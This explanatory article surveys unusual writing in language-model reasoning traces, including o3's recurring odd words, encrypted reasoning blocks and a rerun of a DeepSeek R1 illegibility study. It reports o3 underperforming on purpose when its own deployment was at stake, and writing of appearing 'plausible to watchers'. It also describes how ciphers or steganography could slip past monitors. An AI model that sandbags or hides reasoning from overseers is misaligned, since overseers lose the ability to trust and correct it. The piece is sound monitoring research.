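# Unusual notation and encoding in the reasoning text of language models

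## Reasoning text and the kinds of unusual writing found in it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. Researchers call this work the model's chain of thought, or reasoning text, and call one complete instance a trace. Most traces read like a person's rough notes, but some contain odd vocabulary, sudden changes of language, clipped shorthand, strings of gibberish or a cipher. Proposed explanations range from a training accident to a private code. Judging these explanations requires knowing what the text does for the model and whether the model wrote the text that readers see.

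### How a model uses its own notes

Language models work in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. It then adds the token to the text and runs the stack again. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this limits how much a model can work out at once, and that even the best current models cannot solve a complex problem in a single pass. So the model writes down an intermediate result, which it can use in the next pass.

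A model can use Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It writes 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, which gives 21. Each line after the first uses the remainder from the line before, which the model can read back from its own text.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that on sufficiently difficult tasks a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can understand this text by default. The paper calls this the externalized reasoning property. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only upwards through the layers, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token.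 Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the text.

The first half of that property follows from the architecture, while the second is a habit that models pick up from the vast amount of human writing in their early training. But according to the paper, a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings. Unusual notation may be a sign that the habit is weakening.

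Reasoning text is technically ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then ordinary text, then a marker that opens the "final" channel, and a parser sends the text in each channel to a different place. Scratch work stays out of the answer because the model has learned to use these markers.

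### Why training leaves the style open

Much of a reasoning model's skill comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In each attempt at a problem *x*, the model writes a trace *z* and an answer *a*. The reward R(*x*, *a*) doesn't depend on the trace, but in the simplest version of the method, the update raises the log-probability of the whole sequence, including the trace, log p(*z*, *a* | *x*), in proportion to that reward. A trace written in half-words therefore earns the same reward as one in clean English if both reach the same answer.

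This allows the model to write strangely but doesn't by itself cause it to. Early training on human text still makes ordinary language more likely. Korbak and colleagues worry that this effect may weaken as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning, and they cite older experiments in which models trained with outcome-based rewards drifted away from legible English.

Actual training also includes influences on the reasoning text that are not in the formula. A developer may penalise long traces, which affects the text directly. Training the answers to please human raters may also change how the traces read indirectly, because the same weights usually produce both the trace and the answer.

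### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow the reasoning text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4. A trace scores 4 if it is easy to follow and in the language of the prompt, and 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language, so clear Chinese in reply to an English question scores 0. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A trace that nobody can read as written may still get the top coverage score if an expert finds every step after translating or decoding it.

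Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect relevant features of a model's behaviour from what it writes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly to include evidence from a system's actions and any other available source.

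An invented example shows how the three differ. A physics question comes with a stray note giving the answer as B, and the model answers B because of the note.

- One trace derives B from the laws of motion in tidy English and leaves the note out. It is legible and unfaithful, and a monitor looking for cheating will find nothing in it.
- Another trace reads "abgr fnlf O". This is ROT-13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and it decodes to "note says B". The trace is illegible at sight, yet faithful, and any monitor that knows the rule can catch the cheating.

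A monitor can also fail when the text is clear and faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that the reasoning may be too difficult for a given monitor to judge, so a claim of monitorability should always specify the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides the failures into missing information, poor legibility and error by the monitor. Unusual notation makes text hard to read, so a reader cannot tell whether information is missing too.

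Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the legibility of traces from five 2025 reasoning models on hard benchmarks. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no trace scored below 2 out of 4. The only foreign language the grader detected was Chinese, in occasional traces from DeepSeek-R1. But the study counted only traces that ended in a correct answer, which suited its purpose but excluded the muddled failures where one might expect the strangest writing.

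### The raw trace, the summary and the encrypted block

The raw trace is the sequence of tokens the model wrote. Anyone running an open-weight model can read it, but companies that keep their weights private mostly show something else in its place.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that the visible text is a summary written by a different model and that no setting returns the raw trace. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Evidence about wording therefore depends on which model produced the text and when. A summariser can remove strange phrases or introduce a clipped style. In Anthropic's sample response for the divisor problem above, the summary consists of "Use Euclidean algorithm." and a few bare equations. The summariser wrote this text, though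 it could be mistaken for the model's private shorthand.

The third form, encrypted reasoning, looks the most like a secret code. Alongside the summary, Anthropic's interface returns a field called "signature", which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Websocket events* reference lists an equivalent called "reasoning.encrypted_content". According to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post, the provider's servers do not always keep a conversation between requests, so the customer's program stores it and sends it back each time. The reasoning is encrypted so that the customer cannot read or alter it.

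The encrypted block appears as a long run of letters and digits in Base64, a standard way to write arbitrary data with 64 printable characters. Anyone can decode Base64, turning "c2V2ZW4=" back into "seven", for example. The trace stays secret because the provider encrypts it before encoding it and holds the key. The provider's software, not the model, produces the string from the trace, which may have been in plain English.

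By default, recent Claude models return the signature with an empty text field. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes a user who opened the session logs to inspect the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature and no text.

*Did I Catch Claude Cheating?* is probably a more elaborate misreading. It is a post by a developer whose program has one company's model audit the output of another's. The developer noticed that Claude's thinking blocks stopped after a short preamble, and found what seemed to be the rest in two places. One was an ordinary text block between the thinking block and a tool call, which had an empty signature field and contained phrases such as "Proceeding with verification". The other was the comments at the top of a Python script Claude had written, which included "Actually, looking at the JSON". The developer offered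 two hypotheses: either a bug in the interface was dropping signatures, or Claude had learned to put risky thoughts where they would not be audited.

The second hypothesis rests mostly on the empty signature, which has a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic's documentation describes the signature as a part of thinking blocks that carries encrypted reasoning, so a plain text block doesn't need one. The text block in the developer's log also has empty "thinking" and "tool_use_id" fields, as one would expect if the developer's program printed every kind of block with the same template. The short preamble is also consistent with the documentation, since the first few lines of thinking output are more detailed than the rest on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. A commenter suggested that the output had been summarised. The developer replied that it was too short to trigger summarisation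 and that a summary should have a signature anyway, and the thread does not settle the matter.

Claude did write the code comments, and they do read like scratch work, but they were in plain English in a script the developer could open. If only a learned convention keeps scratch work in its own channel, as Ronacher describes, some of it will appear elsewhere without any intent to hide it.

### Sorting unusual writing by how it looks

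Once it is clear that the model itself wrote a passage, it is safer to start by describing how the passage looks than by guessing what caused it. The invented examples below might each come from a trace about the equation 3*x* + 4 = 25, whose solution is 7.

| What a reader sees | Example | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Notation copied from the task | 3 ⊕ 7 = 25 | The prompt defined *a* ⊕ *b* as *ab* + 4 |
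| Shorthand | 3x=21 → 7, chk ok | Ordinary steps with the small words left out |
| Foreign words | Subtract 4, 所以 3x = 21 | The Chinese word means "so" |
| Familiar words used strangely | Marinate the 4 across and the lantern gives 7 | English words, no evident sense |
| Garbled text | x 7 7 )) the the ;; Sub of | No grammar and no evident rule |
| A true cipher | Gur nafjre vf frira | ROT-13 for "The answer is seven" |
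| Normal prose that might carry a second message | Suppose every variable equals nought | The initial letters spell "seven" |

Notation copied from the prompt is the easiest kind to explain if the reader has the prompt. A reader who sees only the trace will think the model invented it. There is no sharp boundary between shorthand and garbled text, and whether a passage counts as one or the other depends partly on how well the reader knows the subject.

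Reasoning written in a cipher is encoded by definition, because an ordinary reading does not reveal its useful content. Strangely used words are harder to classify, because they might be noise or might have consistent meanings that an outsider has not learned. The recurring vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 model is the best-known example of this uncertainty.

Emmons and colleagues made several of these types of writing to check their automatic grader. They encoded good traces in ROT-13 and Base64, rewrote them in an invented language, replaced words with nonsense while keeping the grammar, and changed language every few words. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. A grader of this kind can thus flag openly odd writing, but it offers little protection against steganography, the hiding of a second message inside text that reads normally, because such text could score full marks.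 Emmons and colleagues exclude deliberate concealment from what their measure tests.

### Why researchers care

Chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method, depends on reading these traces. An automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of harmful intent, so that someone can block an action or look more closely. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state their plans outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers say that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Reasoning traces can also help investigators after an incident. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened, the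 policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*.

The position paper gives two reasons to expect such monitoring to work: models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier ones, though that tendency can change. Unusual notation weakens even the first, stronger reason, because a model that must write out its reasoning could still do so in a form that no one else can follow. The paper calls the opportunity "fragile" partly for this reason. It also warns that a trace can look harmless while the relevant reasoning happens in the model's internal activations.

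Evidence from late 2026 suggests that language models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models can reason without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. The OpenAI team expects models to become harder to monitor as both abilities grow, but calls the two measures imperfect proxies.

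The traces of OpenAI's Astra model reveal less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to its system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Astra also reportedly uses "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. After this caused alarm, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Hashim reports. A model with greater depth would leave steps out of its trace, but the remaining sentences could still be in ordinary English.

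## OpenAI o3's recurring odd words

OpenAI released its o3 reasoning model in April 2025. Most of o3's reasoning text is clipped but readable English, but a few words recur for no obvious reason: "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow", "illusions", "marinade" and "craft". Customers see only summaries of the reasoning, so these odd words became widely known through *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The researchers could read the raw reasoning text, and the paper devotes an appendix to the vocabulary.

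1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, reproduces several of the paper's excerpts. In one, o3's reasoning considers whether "they" will rely only on its tests, then continues "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another, a similar run ends with "Ok I'm going insane", after which the reasoning returns to the form o3 has to fill in and sensibly concludes that o3 did underperform on purpose.

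The same words can also appear in sentences that a reader can more or less follow. The plain-English column below is guesswork from context.

| Word | A fairly readable use | Nearest plain English | A use with no clear sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| craft | "craft message to final" | write the visible answer | – |
| disclaim | "disclaim illusions of oversight" | deny | "disclaim disclaim illusions" |
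| vantage | "inspect vantage of conversation" | what can be seen from there | "they escalate—they vantage" |
| overshadow | "This overshadows user instruction" | overrides | "Ok overshadow." |
| illusions | "illusions of passing test" | false appearance | "But illusions parted." |
| marinade | "Let's marinade" | mull it over, perhaps | "they parted disclaim marinade" |

"Craft" is the easiest of the six words to interpret. o3 tends to use it when it finishes its work in the analysis channel and starts composing what the user will see in the "final" channel. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, the paper's lead author, explained this in August 2026 on *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast, in the episode "RL's a Hell of a Drug".

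### Counting the words

To find the odd words, the researchers compared how often each word occurs in o3's traces with how often it occurs in general web text, and looked for extreme outliers. A March 2026 OpenAI study by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describes this method and uses it again. The web text dates from 2017, before the web began to fill with words that language models overuse.

The result for a word *w* is an over-representation ratio:

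R(*w*) = (rate of *w* in the traces) / (rate of *w* in ordinary text)

Each rate is the number of times the word occurs divided by the total number of words. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the word about as often as people on the web do. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a later post by the typology's writer, cites the paper's finding that the model uses "overshadow" at up to 60,000 times its rate in web text.

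How often a reader would see "overshadow" in a trace also depends on how rare the word is in ordinary text. Suppose it occurs once in every five million words of web text, or 0.2 times per million. At 60,000 times that rate, it would occur 12,000 times per million words, or about once in every 83, so a 2,000-word trace would contain it about 24 times. If the web rate were a hundred times lower, the same ratio would mean one "overshadow" in every 8,300 words, and most readers would never notice it. Only rare words can have ratios this large. "The" makes up about a twentieth of English text, so its ratio could not exceed about 20 even if a model wrote nothing else.

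Web text is a poor comparison for reasoning text, because people's rough working on a chemistry problem would also use "compute" and "axial" unusually often. A better comparison is the same model earlier in its training, and that evidence is fairly strong. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that the odd words occurred at tiny rates when reinforcement learning for capabilities began, close to those in the 2017 web text, and rose steeply as that training continued. The kind of writing can't explain this rise, because the model was writing reasoning text throughout.

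The researchers were also surprised to find that the words were more frequent per reasoning token on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, than in the alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it might deceive or break rules. The mix of words also varied by task, with "illusions" very common in some and "marinade" more prominent in others.

The counts are evidence against the most sinister explanation of the vocabulary, that o3 uses it to hide bad intentions. An opinion post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, describes o3's reasoning as clearly optimised to be illegible to "the watchers", o3's own term for whoever may be checking on it. If the words served to hide bad intentions, one would expect most of them where the model has something to hide, and it has very little to hide when answering a question about organic chemistry. A habit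 of concealment could in principle spread to every task, but the counts give no reason to think it did.

Averages like these can hide clumping. A reader counted 114 uses of "marinade" in the published traces from one test of deliberate underperformance, and 100 of them were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A model that occasionally gets stuck in a loop can therefore have the same average as one that uses a word steadily. The share of traces that contain the word at least once would help distinguish the two.

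### Did the researchers pick the strangest examples?

In the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, the post's author put little weight on o3's oddities because outsiders see so few traces, and guessed that the published ones might be the strangest in a thousand. This worry is reasonable for a model whose traces are mostly private, since anyone with access to millions of them could find something bizarre, and bizarre excerpts spread easily.

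Another commenter cited the word counts, arguing that a word appearing at thousands of times its normal rate can't be a one-in-a-thousand oddity. Schoen added that the paper almost always pairs a hand-picked example with randomly selected ones to address this criticism. The author conceded that "the weird words are very common" but still objected that the traces shown came mostly from alignment tests, where a word like "overshadow" looks ominous. The same word scattered through a school arithmetic problem might look like boring filler.

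Schoen replied that the science questions had the higher rates. Those rates show how common the words are outside alignment tests, but they don't fully show how the words read in context. An outside reader gave some informal evidence of this after comparing o3 with other models on GPQA questions. The reader found that a typical o3 trace begins oddly but legibly and is soon full of "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". In a chemistry trace the reader posted, a sensible question about the orientation of an enolate is followed by "Let's vantage illusions parted."

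### Looking for a dictionary

The researchers first hoped to work out what each word stood for and then read the traces by substitution, but they gave up because the meanings kept changing. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that, by his informal estimate, the terms make a lot of sense about a third of the time and not much sense the rest. The cases that make sense are the ones closest to ordinary English. He noted that readers recognise meaning most easily when the usage is familiar, so the other cases could have consistent meanings that readers miss. He has at least never seen "illusions" used for something completely unrelated, such as a truck.

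The estimate is the impression of one expert who has read an unusual number of raw traces. Nobody has published a test in which several readers independently interpret the same passages and compare their answers. Such a test would be a simple way to find out how much of the third depends on the text and how much on the reader.

Some of o3's odd words have more consistent meanings than others. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports from the 2025 paper that "watchers" often meant human overseers and that "fudge" and "cunning" were associated with breaking rules, while the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" varied from one use to the next. In an excerpt that 1a3orn quotes, o3 writes of wanting to "appear plausible to watchers" who might run tests, where the meaning of "watchers" is clear from context.

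Even the steadier words changed in use during training. In five of the alignment tests, OpenAI tracked what "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to at successive points in o3's capabilities training. The model rarely used these words early on. Later it used them more, and a growing share of the uses referred to someone or something outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, "watcher" might first refer to whatever checks the answer to a puzzle within the scenario, and later to whoever is grading the model. A language model classified the uses, so the result depends on how that model interpreted ambiguous sentences.

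The word "Redwood" can mislead people reading the reasoning text. The evaluator METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had not made it. OpenAI suggests that this may not be a factual error, since the o3 traces seem to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In those five tests, the name came up more often than "OpenAI", and its rate reached 0.35 per thousand reasoning tokens. A reader who took the word literally would misread a passage that seemed clear, which is unlikely to happen with an obviously odd phrase such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". OpenAI says that it took extensive manual review to spot terms like "watchers".

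All this makes it hard to prove anything from a trace. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that the slowest part of the 2025 work was checking that each supposed case of misbehaviour had no innocent explanation. In a comment on *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, he wrote that o3's reasoning is often compatible with "many mutually exclusive stories" about why it acted that way.

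The researchers got around this by changing the situation and observing what the model did, which doesn't require knowing what "illusions" means. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, and it sometimes answered badly on purpose. In at least half of those cases, its trace gave five or more reasons, including confusion about the instructions and a belief that the user wanted low scores. When the researchers varied the consequence, o3 underperformed only if its own deployment or capabilities were at stake.

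### Putting the words into a prompt

If the words had a settled private meaning for o3, they might affect it when someone else wrote them. One commenter in an online discussion tested this by asking o3 for a new kind of sudoku with a short set of rules and adding strings such as "disclaim vantage overshadow overshadow" to the ends of the prompt's sentences. o3 designed the puzzle without mentioning the strings. When the commenter used other out-of-place words instead, including "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 mentioned the phrase and judged it a stylistic choice that did not affect the puzzle.

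The commenter tentatively concluded that the odd words work like padding. They might nudge the model's internal state in some simple direction without having a meaning or following grammar. Others objected that o3 sometimes inflects the words and fits them into sentences, as in "This overshadows user instruction", which o3 follows with an explanation that the developer's instructions outrank the user's. The commenter replied that "overshadows" may be a different token from "overshadow", so the two needn't behave alike. But the commenter then doubted the padding theory for another reason, which was that the phrase that accounts for most uses of "marinade" seemed too regular for pure padding.

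A second person repeated the experiment and got a less clear result. With the same "glitch" prompt, o3's only reference to the inserted words was a wish for "a more glitchy feel". With near-synonyms of the odd words ("renounce sauce renounce visions"), it said briefly that the user had mentioned renouncing references. The experimenter thought o3 had made this up, but it may have been a reasonable guess, since "sauce" is internet slang for a source.

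This is weak evidence that o3 passes over its own odd words more readily than other nonsense. "Glitch" is also a usable theme for a puzzle, unlike "disclaim", and a few runs of each prompt can't show whether this difference or a special status for o3's words explains the result. Both people were also reading summaries, so o3 may have commented on the strings in its raw trace. A proper test would use many prompts and many substitute words matched for rarity and topic. It would also compare o3's answers, which are not summarised.

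Even a clear result would not settle the main question, because a word could be useful when the model produces it while reasoning but have no effect when it appears in a user's prompt.

### Asking o3 what they mean

Asking o3 directly about the words has not explained them. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that when someone asks the model in ordinary conversation about the things it keeps writing, it responds as if it had never come across them. Another user showed o3 five of the words and asked what they might mean, but learned nothing.

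In the most determined attempt, the experimenter gave o3 the string "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and told it to think until it had worked out the meaning. o3 treated the string as a word puzzle. It counted the letters and turned the counts into other letters, then tried the initials of synonyms ("soak" for "marinade", "split" for "parted"), and then shifted each initial along the alphabet. None of these methods produced a message. Partway through, o3 got stuck in a loop of the words it was analysing and repeated one fourteen-word phrase fourteen times, by the experimenter's count. It ended the loop with "(lol)" and went back to the puzzle. It never connected the words in the question with the words it had just been writing.

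Schoen attributes such failures to the channels being very different for the model, so that what it writes in its analysis may not be available to it in conversation. This explains the first two attempts better than the third, in which the question's words and the model's own loop appeared side by side in the same reasoning text.

The failures show that o3 can't define the words when asked, and they make a deliberate private code less plausible, since we would expect a model using a code to recognise it. They don't show that the words have no effect. A model has no reliable access to its own workings, so a token could affect later computation without the model being able to say how. If o3 had supplied definitions, they would have needed checking against the traces, because language models readily invent explanations for nonsense.

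It would be more informative to delete the odd words from a trace, let the model continue, and see whether its answers get worse. 1a3orn expects removal to hurt performance a great deal if the words are part of an efficient new language, but little or not at all if they are by-products that training happened to reinforce. Nobody has published such a test on o3's vocabulary. In a comment on the typology, Schoen agreed with a forecast that removal would do some harm, though not much. By August 2026 he still had no public results on what happens inside the model at these tokens. He told The Cognitive Revolution he would bet that the words are much closer to noise than to a hidden code, with some signal that the model sometimes uses.

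### What safety training added

The long repeated strings seem to have a different origin from the odd vocabulary. When the 2025 paper came out, Schoen thought capabilities training had produced both. He later gained access to versions of o3 saved after capabilities training but before safety training, and found far fewer repeated strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" in them. In his comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, he attributes the extreme repetition almost entirely to safety training.

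That stage included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning text. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason explicitly about a written safety policy, so the example texts it imitates include reasoning as well as answers. The repetition in o3's traces got worse, although this training might have been expected to tidy them. The result surprised Schoen, and no one has explained how it happened.

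The earlier traces are still strange. In one that Schoen posted under *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, o3 is working out why a test would reward low scores. It writes "But overshadow parted illusions" and a colon, followed by an intelligible next step about how a typical model would perform. The three odd words appear where a person might write "but here's the catch". Another participant in the discussion, who agreed that the loops serve no purpose, found even these earlier traces much less legible than those of any other company's model.

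The finding rests on a comparison of two stages of one model, and only a handful of the earlier traces are public. Safety training has several components, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun it with one of them left out. Schoen says the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning must damage legibility, but it does show that "o3's odd language" covers at least two phenomena. The vocabulary grew and changed its meaning during capabilities training, which Schoen counts as evidence in a wider dispute over whether such training produces unreadable text by default. The worst repetition came after that training, so the most quoted excerpts are poor evidence of its effects.

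### GPT-5 and later models

Excerpts that METR published from the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look much like o3's and include "marinade" and "illusions", according to a commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*. GPT-5 also has a new habit of replacing the last word of a sentence with a blank and quotation marks, so a sentence about something the model must remember may leave out what that thing is. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that he doesn't know what the blanks are for.

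There is less evidence about later models. The same commenter found two published GPT-5.2 traces that contained none of the odd words but were still clipped like o3's. There were no reports on whether GPT-5.3-Codex used the vocabulary, though its system card describes an increase in non-English words. Schoen, who worked on the evaluation, says that the traces of the newer GPT-5 models read much more like a polite assistant's prose. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* also describes o3 as much stranger than its successors. Nobody outside OpenAI has a count for the later models, made in the same way as the one for o3, that would show how far each word has declined.

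*The Unintelligibility Is Ours* speculates that the GPT-5 series uses o3's odd words because OpenAI trained it partly on o3's reasoning traces. The commenter suggests a shared base model as another possible explanation. OpenAI has confirmed neither. Schoen regrets that GPT-OSS-120B shows none of this language, since outsiders could have studied it in an open-weight model.

The cleaner prose of later models does not reassure Schoen. He argued on The Cognitive Revolution that a messy trace at least suggests that nobody trained the model to make its reasoning look nice, while a polished one may mean that somebody did, perhaps making the reasoning less candid. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* argues that o3's repetition was more likely a fault that better training would remove, improving both clarity and performance. A tidy trace is consistent with both explanations, and OpenAI has not published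 the training details needed to distinguish them.

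## DeepSeek R1's unreadable passages and the rerun that did not reproduce them

Outsiders can study strange reasoning text much more easily in open-weight models than in o3. The best-known evidence of garbled reasoning in such models comes from a 2025 study that tested R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When someone reran the R1 part of the study through a different hosting company, the gibberish disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the first host was running the model incorrectly.

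### What the study measured

Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Three of them often wrote illegible reasoning: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. All three models mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in the final response. Claude models' reasoning was notably easier to read. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions led to less legible reasoning.

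One R1 trace includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The string "takeoffwhetherdenumg" appears a few words later, followed by what looks like the start of a sentence about organic products, then a fragment of Vietnamese, then a boxed answer. Unlike o3's traces, the passage does not repeat particular words.

The R1 test used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of the science benchmark on which o3 often used its odd words. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder and drew three samples per question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how illegible each trace was. In its written explanations, GPT-4o described traces that scored 5 as "moderately legible". R1 averaged 4.30, and the paper reported that 29.4% of its traces scored above 7. R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and QwQ 3.78, while smaller models trained on R1's outputs averaged about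 3.3.

### Cutting the trace where it stops making sense

Jose also ran a removal test, the kind of experiment that nobody has published for o3's vocabulary. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question normally, and the experimenter saves the trace.
2. The experimenter finds where the trace crosses a set threshold of illegibility and cuts it there.
3. The experimenter puts the shortened trace back into the model's reasoning channel, as if the model had just written it. This is called prefilling.
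4. The model has to answer from what is left, and the experimenter compares its accuracy with its accuracy when it has the full trace.

Accuracy fell by 53%. If that is a relative fall, a model that had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would now answer about 28. Jose took this to suggest that the illegible portions contribute to performance even though a monitor can't easily read them.

A cut trace differs from a normal one in more ways than the missing gibberish. A model's reasoning rarely stops halfway through and gives way to an answer, so the model may do badly just because the situation is unfamiliar. Jose raised this problem before the paper came out, in a discussion of 1a3orn's typology, where he wrote that a real contribution from the odd tokens is hard to separate from the effect of removing tokens the model would normally use. Jose also made the forecast of slight harm that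 Schoen agreed with, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 53% unless the cut removed more than the odd tokens.

Cutting the trace at a threshold probably removed usable steps along with the nonsense, since a long garbled stretch can contain, for example, an equation between two runs of nonsense. It also left the model with less reasoning. An experimenter could test whether this shortening explains the drop in accuracy by cutting an equal length of readable text from other traces. If accuracy fell just as far, the illegible passages would have no special role.

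In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how much harm an unfamiliar trace does by itself. They used nine open-weight models, including QwQ-32B and several of the small models trained on R1's outputs. On problems that every model had solved, they altered the model's own trace at a chosen point, discarded everything after it, and let the model continue eight times from each altered trace. One alteration scattered random characters through a reasoning step until they made up a third of it. Another replaced the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia.

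In most conditions, the models recovered on almost every problem, getting at least five of the eight continuations right, although the noise could more than triple the length of their reasoning. Unfamiliar text alone is therefore not enough to ruin a model's answer if the model can keep reasoning after it. Jose's test didn't allow the model to do that, so these results can't rule out the confound there.

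When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, accuracy dropped. They compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning had survived. The paraphrases kept the steps of the argument but removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to prompt the models to catch their own mistakes.

### Comparing many traces for the same question

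Another of Jose's experiments avoids the problem because it does not alter the traces. He generated 100 samples for each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible traces led to correct answers more often. Comparing answers to the same question also controls for difficulty. Hard questions produce both less legible text and more errors, so a comparison across questions would make illegibility look harmful even if it had no effect.

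Legibility and accuracy had very little overall correlation. Accuracy did rise or fall with legibility on many individual questions, but some of these differences would be expected by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the accuracy of its 50 most legible traces and its 50 least legible traces will differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time through luck alone.

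This result doesn't fit well with the idea that illegible text gives a model an advantage, since the less legible traces should then have done better. It also doesn't show that the text is useless, because readable and unreadable traces might work equally well if both contain the useful steps.

### The same code on a different host

Few people have the hardware to run a model as large as R1, so most researchers pay a hosting company to run it. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts and, by default, selects the host itself. The hosts are all supposed to run the same weights, but each sets up its own software.

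The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal through OpenRouter and usually found its traces fluent throughout. The exceptions came from badly configured hosts, where R1 sometimes produced what nostalgebraist called "token soup", words that seemed to be picked almost at random from the model's whole vocabulary. This happened in both its reasoning and its answers. The examples in Jose's paper looked the same to nostalgebraist, who offered to bet that the effect would vary from host to host.

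Jose answered that he had also seen legible R1 traces, but he remembered them coming from hosts marked as running a quantised version. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can make the model slightly worse. On this account, the original R1 produced the garbled text, and the legible traces came from a degraded copy.

In April 2026, nostalgebraist tested this in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using Jose's code and changing only the host. Jose's settings had listed two hosts, but according to the saved records, every request had gone to one of them, Targon. Neither still offered R1, and the only two hosts that did were Azure and Novita. Azure often returned empty answers, apparently because the model ran out of space while still reasoning, so nostalgebraist used Novita.

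The rerun's average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the paper. No trace scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The problems GPT-4o identified in those three were verbose explanations, repetition and hard-to-follow chemical names. The table gives the figures nostalgebraist calculated from both runs' data.

| | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
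| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% doesn't match the paper's 29.4%, and nostalgebraist could not find a run in Jose's shared data that gave the published percentages. The difference hardly matters here because the rerun's figure is zero.

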